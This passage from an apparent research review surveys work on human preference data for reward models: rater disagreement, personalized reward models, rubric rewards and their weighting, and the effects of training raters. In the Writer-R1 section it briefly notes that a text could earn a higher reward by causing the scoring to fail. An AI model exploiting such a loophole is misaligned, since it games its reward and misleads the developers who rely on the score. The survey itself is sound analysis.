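The correlation ρ accounts for raters who find two outputs very similar and so like or dislike both. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

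They then divided the possible differences into five labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A or B, and a larger one is a significant preference for A or B. Suppose A's mean is half a point above B's and ρ is zero.

| σ of each output | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
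|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 26% | 16% | 8% |

A has the same lead in both rows, but only the second row predicts that about a quarter of raters will choose B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are close to those in the raters' labels.

To find divisive pairs, the researchers calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. A low value predicts disagreement. They tested this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair scores as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Ordinary reward models had done slightly worse than chance on this test. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for a Bradley–Terry model to 0.615 for the new model, and on HelpSteer2 it rose from 0.482 to 0.582.

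An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for detecting diverging pairs. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because each pair has only four votes, so which pairs count as diverging depends partly on chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier model of this kind learns only from which response won and ignores ties and strength of preference. It reached an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 66.4% for the new model. Ties and strengths may therefore be worth keeping, though the two models also differ in how they handle correlation.

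Zhang and colleagues used a related model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. They read the 50 prompts their model rated most divisive and found 21 where some answers complied with the request and others refused. The judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. A developer could remove such prompts or set a policy for them. But σ doesn't show which response is right, because it can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposing views from many undecided raters.

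### Predicting one person's votes

A model given information about the voter could do better still. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a benchmark built from the votes of 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The benchmark keeps only people with at least five pairs, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalization, and pairs on which five model judges disagreed. In the paper's method, a language model guesses the reasons for a user's past choices, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices by the same user, and writes a short persona from them.

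In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented a model that writes a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, based on the user's earlier choices, and then scores both outputs against the list. They compared it with other methods on the same benchmark, using base models with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Uses the voter's history | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
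| Bradley–Terry, trained on many users' votes | No | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Yes | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Variational Preference Learning | Yes | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pluralistic Alignment | Yes | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with personas | Yes | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | Yes | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaged over 24 scorings | Yes | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The ordinary reward model, which receives no information about the voter, beat three personalized methods by five points or more. The comparison somewhat favored the ordinary model, which could be trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. Adding personas to it made little difference, and Ryan and colleagues found in their own tests that any gains were within the margin of error.

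P-GenRM improved on the ordinary model, but it also reasons before scoring, so some of its lead may come from that reasoning rather than from knowing the user. Better evidence comes from a test in which it scored outputs using only the histories of eight similar users. Accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so the user's own history must have contained something useful. This might have been the user's taste or the subject being discussed, since PRISM participants often made several choices on one topic.

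Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. With the largest model they tried, a second language model judged that the persona matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's 46% to 47% of the time. The personas therefore contained a little information specific to the individual.

### Personalization when people contradict themselves

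Low self-agreement limits how well any model can predict a person's votes. If the participants in the three-day retest made their usual choice 80% of the time, even a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right only 80% of the time.

Personalization can help only if raters differ in their usual choices. If they all share the same one, an ordinary model also reaches 80%. If usual choices split 75 to 25, the more popular output gets 65% of the votes (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), so an ordinary model can't exceed 65% and personalization could add up to 15 points. Two strangers agree 68% of the time in the first case and 54.5% in the second. The gap between self-agreement and agreement with strangers therefore shows how much personalization could gain.

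The usual datasets for personalization don't show this gap. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) couldn't use the original PRISM data directly because it needed users who had judged the same prompts, and PRISM's participants had not.

Inconsistency also makes a taste harder to learn. The median Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark supplied seven pairs. If all seven tested one taste and she followed it 80% of the time, there would be a 97% chance that most of her choices revealed it. If she followed it only 60% of the time, the chance would fall to 71%. Seven real pairs will rarely all test the same taste, so the true chances are lower. An ordinary model with a setting for something simple, such as bullet points or paragraphs, may serve some users better.

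### Writing down the criteria

Raters may also disagree because nobody has told them what "better" means. A rubric states the criteria, and a formula combines a language model's grades on them into a reward:

reward = Σ (weight × points earned) / Σ (weight × points available)

Suppose a rubric for the necklace question weights considering what the recipient usually wears at 3, comparing prices at 2 and staying under 100 words at 1. A long answer that meets the first two criteria scores 5/6, or 0.83, and a short one that meets the first and third scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the weight on brevity rises to 3, the long answer scores 0.63 and the short one 0.75. Two people who accept the same three criteria can therefore disagree about which answer is better if they weight the criteria differently.

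Developers set the weights of a rubric's criteria in various ways. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design. An exam question is more informative if strong students get it right and weak ones don't, and the method weights criteria on the same principle. This raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over a standard training method. But it assumes that all the criteria are signs of a single underlying quality, which is reasonable for many medical answers but doubtful for poems, since making a poem wittier may make it less tender.

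In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read ten of the participants' votes at a time and proposed criteria that might explain them. After five rounds it merged the duplicates, which in one case left 12 criteria. A logistic regression then found the weights for these criteria that best predicted the votes. The researchers used only the 291 strong preferences, and always tested the regression on people who were not in its training data.

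| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the response written without the user's stored details | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 judging directly | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 judging with the written criteria | 59.6% |
| Criteria with learned weights | 72.8% |

(The paper's introduction gives 59.6% as the figure for direct judging, but its results table assigns that figure to the judge with criteria.)

Writing the criteria down added only 1.5 points, and learning how much each one mattered to people added another 13. However, GPT-5.2 had not seen any of the votes, and the study didn't train an ordinary reward model on them, so the gain may come from the training data rather than the rubric.

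The two largest weights were for presentation. A difference of one standard deviation in the number of headings multiplied the odds of winning by 1.9, and the same difference in relative length multiplied them by 1.8. Relevance of the stored details came third, at 1.5. The learned rubric predicts votes much better than GPT-5.2 did, but it also reproduces any bias the voters had toward headings. A developer can at least see that weight and reduce it, which is much harder with a reward model that returns only a number.

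The paper describes 72.8% as close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences, but at that repeat rate the accuracy ceiling could be as high as 85%.

### Rubric rewards in training

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial that used rubrics to improve a model's outputs rather than to predict votes. Researchers trained the model on prompts with complex instructions, using an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the answers became a third shorter, a welcome contrast with training that rewards length. However, the researchers had used the same 81 prompts to pick the best version of the model, and they did not ask people whether they preferred the new answers.

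*Writer-R1* (2026) applies rubric rewards to open-ended writing. A language model scores and comments on each text for every item in its rubric, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum. If the scoring fails, the reward is 0.4. A text that would score below 0.4 could therefore get a higher reward by causing a failure, though such failures may be too rare to matter. Rubrics for writing also need to be tested with readers, since a story can meet every item and still be dull.

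### Who writes the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by language models on 1,147 pairs of answers. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one. DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy was 38.8% without a rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

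One prompt asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without an interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

Two features of the benchmark make the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also told the senior reviewer to keep only criteria the annotators agreed on and to remove subjective ones. The human rubrics therefore cover the aspects of quality that are easiest to agree on. The researchers warn that a checklist may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

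Even a good rubric can leave two answers tied. On one question about hydration, both answers met every criterion, and the judge chose one because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", which was not in the rubric.

People can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers against detailed rubrics. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics. A rubric can therefore replace one disagreement about which answer is better with several smaller ones about criteria, which still helps if it shows the developer which criterion people disagree about.

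In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried rewriting the criteria that caused disagreement among five language model judges. They split each rubric into small criteria, identified the most contested ones and had another model clarify them. As a control, they made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen criteria. On news summaries, clarifying the contested criteria raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on alpha, which corrects for chance, and the control edits raised it much less. Agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not improve (estimated change −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). The clearer wording apparently led the judges to share one reading of the rubric, but that reading was no closer to what the experts meant. On medical conversations, the edits improved neither kind of agreement.

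Researchers can also ask raters to give reasons for their votes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that reward models which explain their choices often pick the right output for a different reason from the human's, as in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices. In one example, the prompt asked for a comforting message to a friend who had lost his job. The human critic objected that one message dismissed the friend's feelings, while the model's critique was that the other was too sombre. Rewarding models for matching the core of the human critique, as well as the vote, made them more accurate.

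Written critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to extend them to pairs that have only votes. But the method treats the reason a person gives as the correct one. The choice-blindness experiment gives reason to doubt this, since people fluently justified choices they had not made. A critique written before the vote might be a better guide to the person's reasons, but writing it could also change the vote.

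### Training people to fit the model

If the procedure for collecting judgements affects what people choose, a developer can pick one that suits how the data will be used. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game instead of text. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving.

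A learning algorithm relies on an assumption about what such a comparison means. One assumption, called partial return, is that people prefer the stretch that collects more points. The other, called regret, is that they prefer the stretch whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. If a car picks up coins while driving away from its destination, people may prefer that stretch under the first assumption but not the second.

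The researchers first displayed a model's score beside each stretch, and people's choices moved towards that model. This is impossible in practice, because nobody would need to collect preferences if they already knew the scores. The researchers next taught people to apply one of the two models, with ten participants in each group, and choices again moved towards the model taught. When participants switched to a new game, only the training in partial return carried over. Those trained in the regret model reported more trouble concentrating.

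Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards partial return. The wording meant to encourage regret had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the effect of a new wording is clearly hard to predict.

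This could be better measurement or mere conformity, and the researchers can tell which because they know the game's true scoring rules. In most of the trials, the reward learned from the influenced participants' data produced good driving more often. But closer conformity didn't guarantee better measurement, even though everyone knew the scoring rules. People trained in partial return followed that model more closely than the control group did, yet the reward learned from their choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return model itself.

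Poems have no known scoring rules. If a developer teaches raters to reward vivid imagery, the raters will agree more often and a reward model will predict their votes better, whether or not readers care about imagery. Training raters makes sense when the developer has a standard to apply, as with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and the developer should say so. Developers can't use trained raters' votes to learn what people preferred before the training.

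Some interventions correct raters' mistaken beliefs instead of imposing a standard. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on her choice could send a less capable car over the edge. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities changed their preferences. Telling raters the truth about those abilities should make their votes more useful without telling them what to value.

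### Ties, repeats and new wordings

A tie button helps with non-attitudes because a rater without a preference doesn't have to invent one. Jia and colleagues studied 10,794 creative and practical Arena comparisons, excluding pairs marked as both bad, and voters chose a tie in 21% of them. At that rate, a developer who wants 10,000 decisive votes has to collect about 12,700, which at 50 cents each costs an extra $1,350. The ties are still useful if the reward model can learn from them, as the model with means and standard deviations does.

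However, a single button can mean "equally good", "equally bad" or "I can't tell", which call for different responses from a developer, and a tired rater may press it to save effort. A preference also does not mean that the other answer was unacceptable, since annotators who reread some of these pairs nearly always found both answers acceptable. Asking separately whether each answer is acceptable would record this but make the task longer.

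Repeated items are easy to add but hard to time. Raters remember their answer if the repeat comes too soon, and some won't return if it comes days later. Reversing the order of the options in half of the repeats would also show how often raters' choices depend on position.

Alternative wordings of a prompt take more work, because someone has to write them and check that they ask for the same thing. Most of the similar prompts in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm data did not. For preference judgements, it may be easier to keep the prompt the same and change the question put to the rater. For example, a developer could ask her which answer she would rather receive and, later, which she would send to a friend. If the preferred answer changes, the two questions measure different things, and the developer has to decide which one matters.

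### Filtering out inconsistent raters

No trial has shown that removing raters who answer repeated items inconsistently improves the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues showed only that filtering changes some majority labels on harmfulness, not that the new labels are better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left slight preferences out of both training and testing, so it can't show whether including them would have helped.

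Filtering out people whose choices are inconsistent would probably bring a small benefit at best. In Wu's experiment, flipping a random 20% of the training labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so removing that much random error couldn't raise accuracy by much more. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and it may remove people whose choices vary because they read each answer carefully, while keeping those who always pick the longer one.

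A fair trial would train one reward model on all the votes, another on only the votes of consistent raters, and a third on a random sample the same size as the second set. It would then test all three on new votes from all raters, including the inconsistent ones. It should also check winning advice against later outcomes and winning summaries against their source texts, because keeping only consistent raters could make votes easier to predict without making them more valid.
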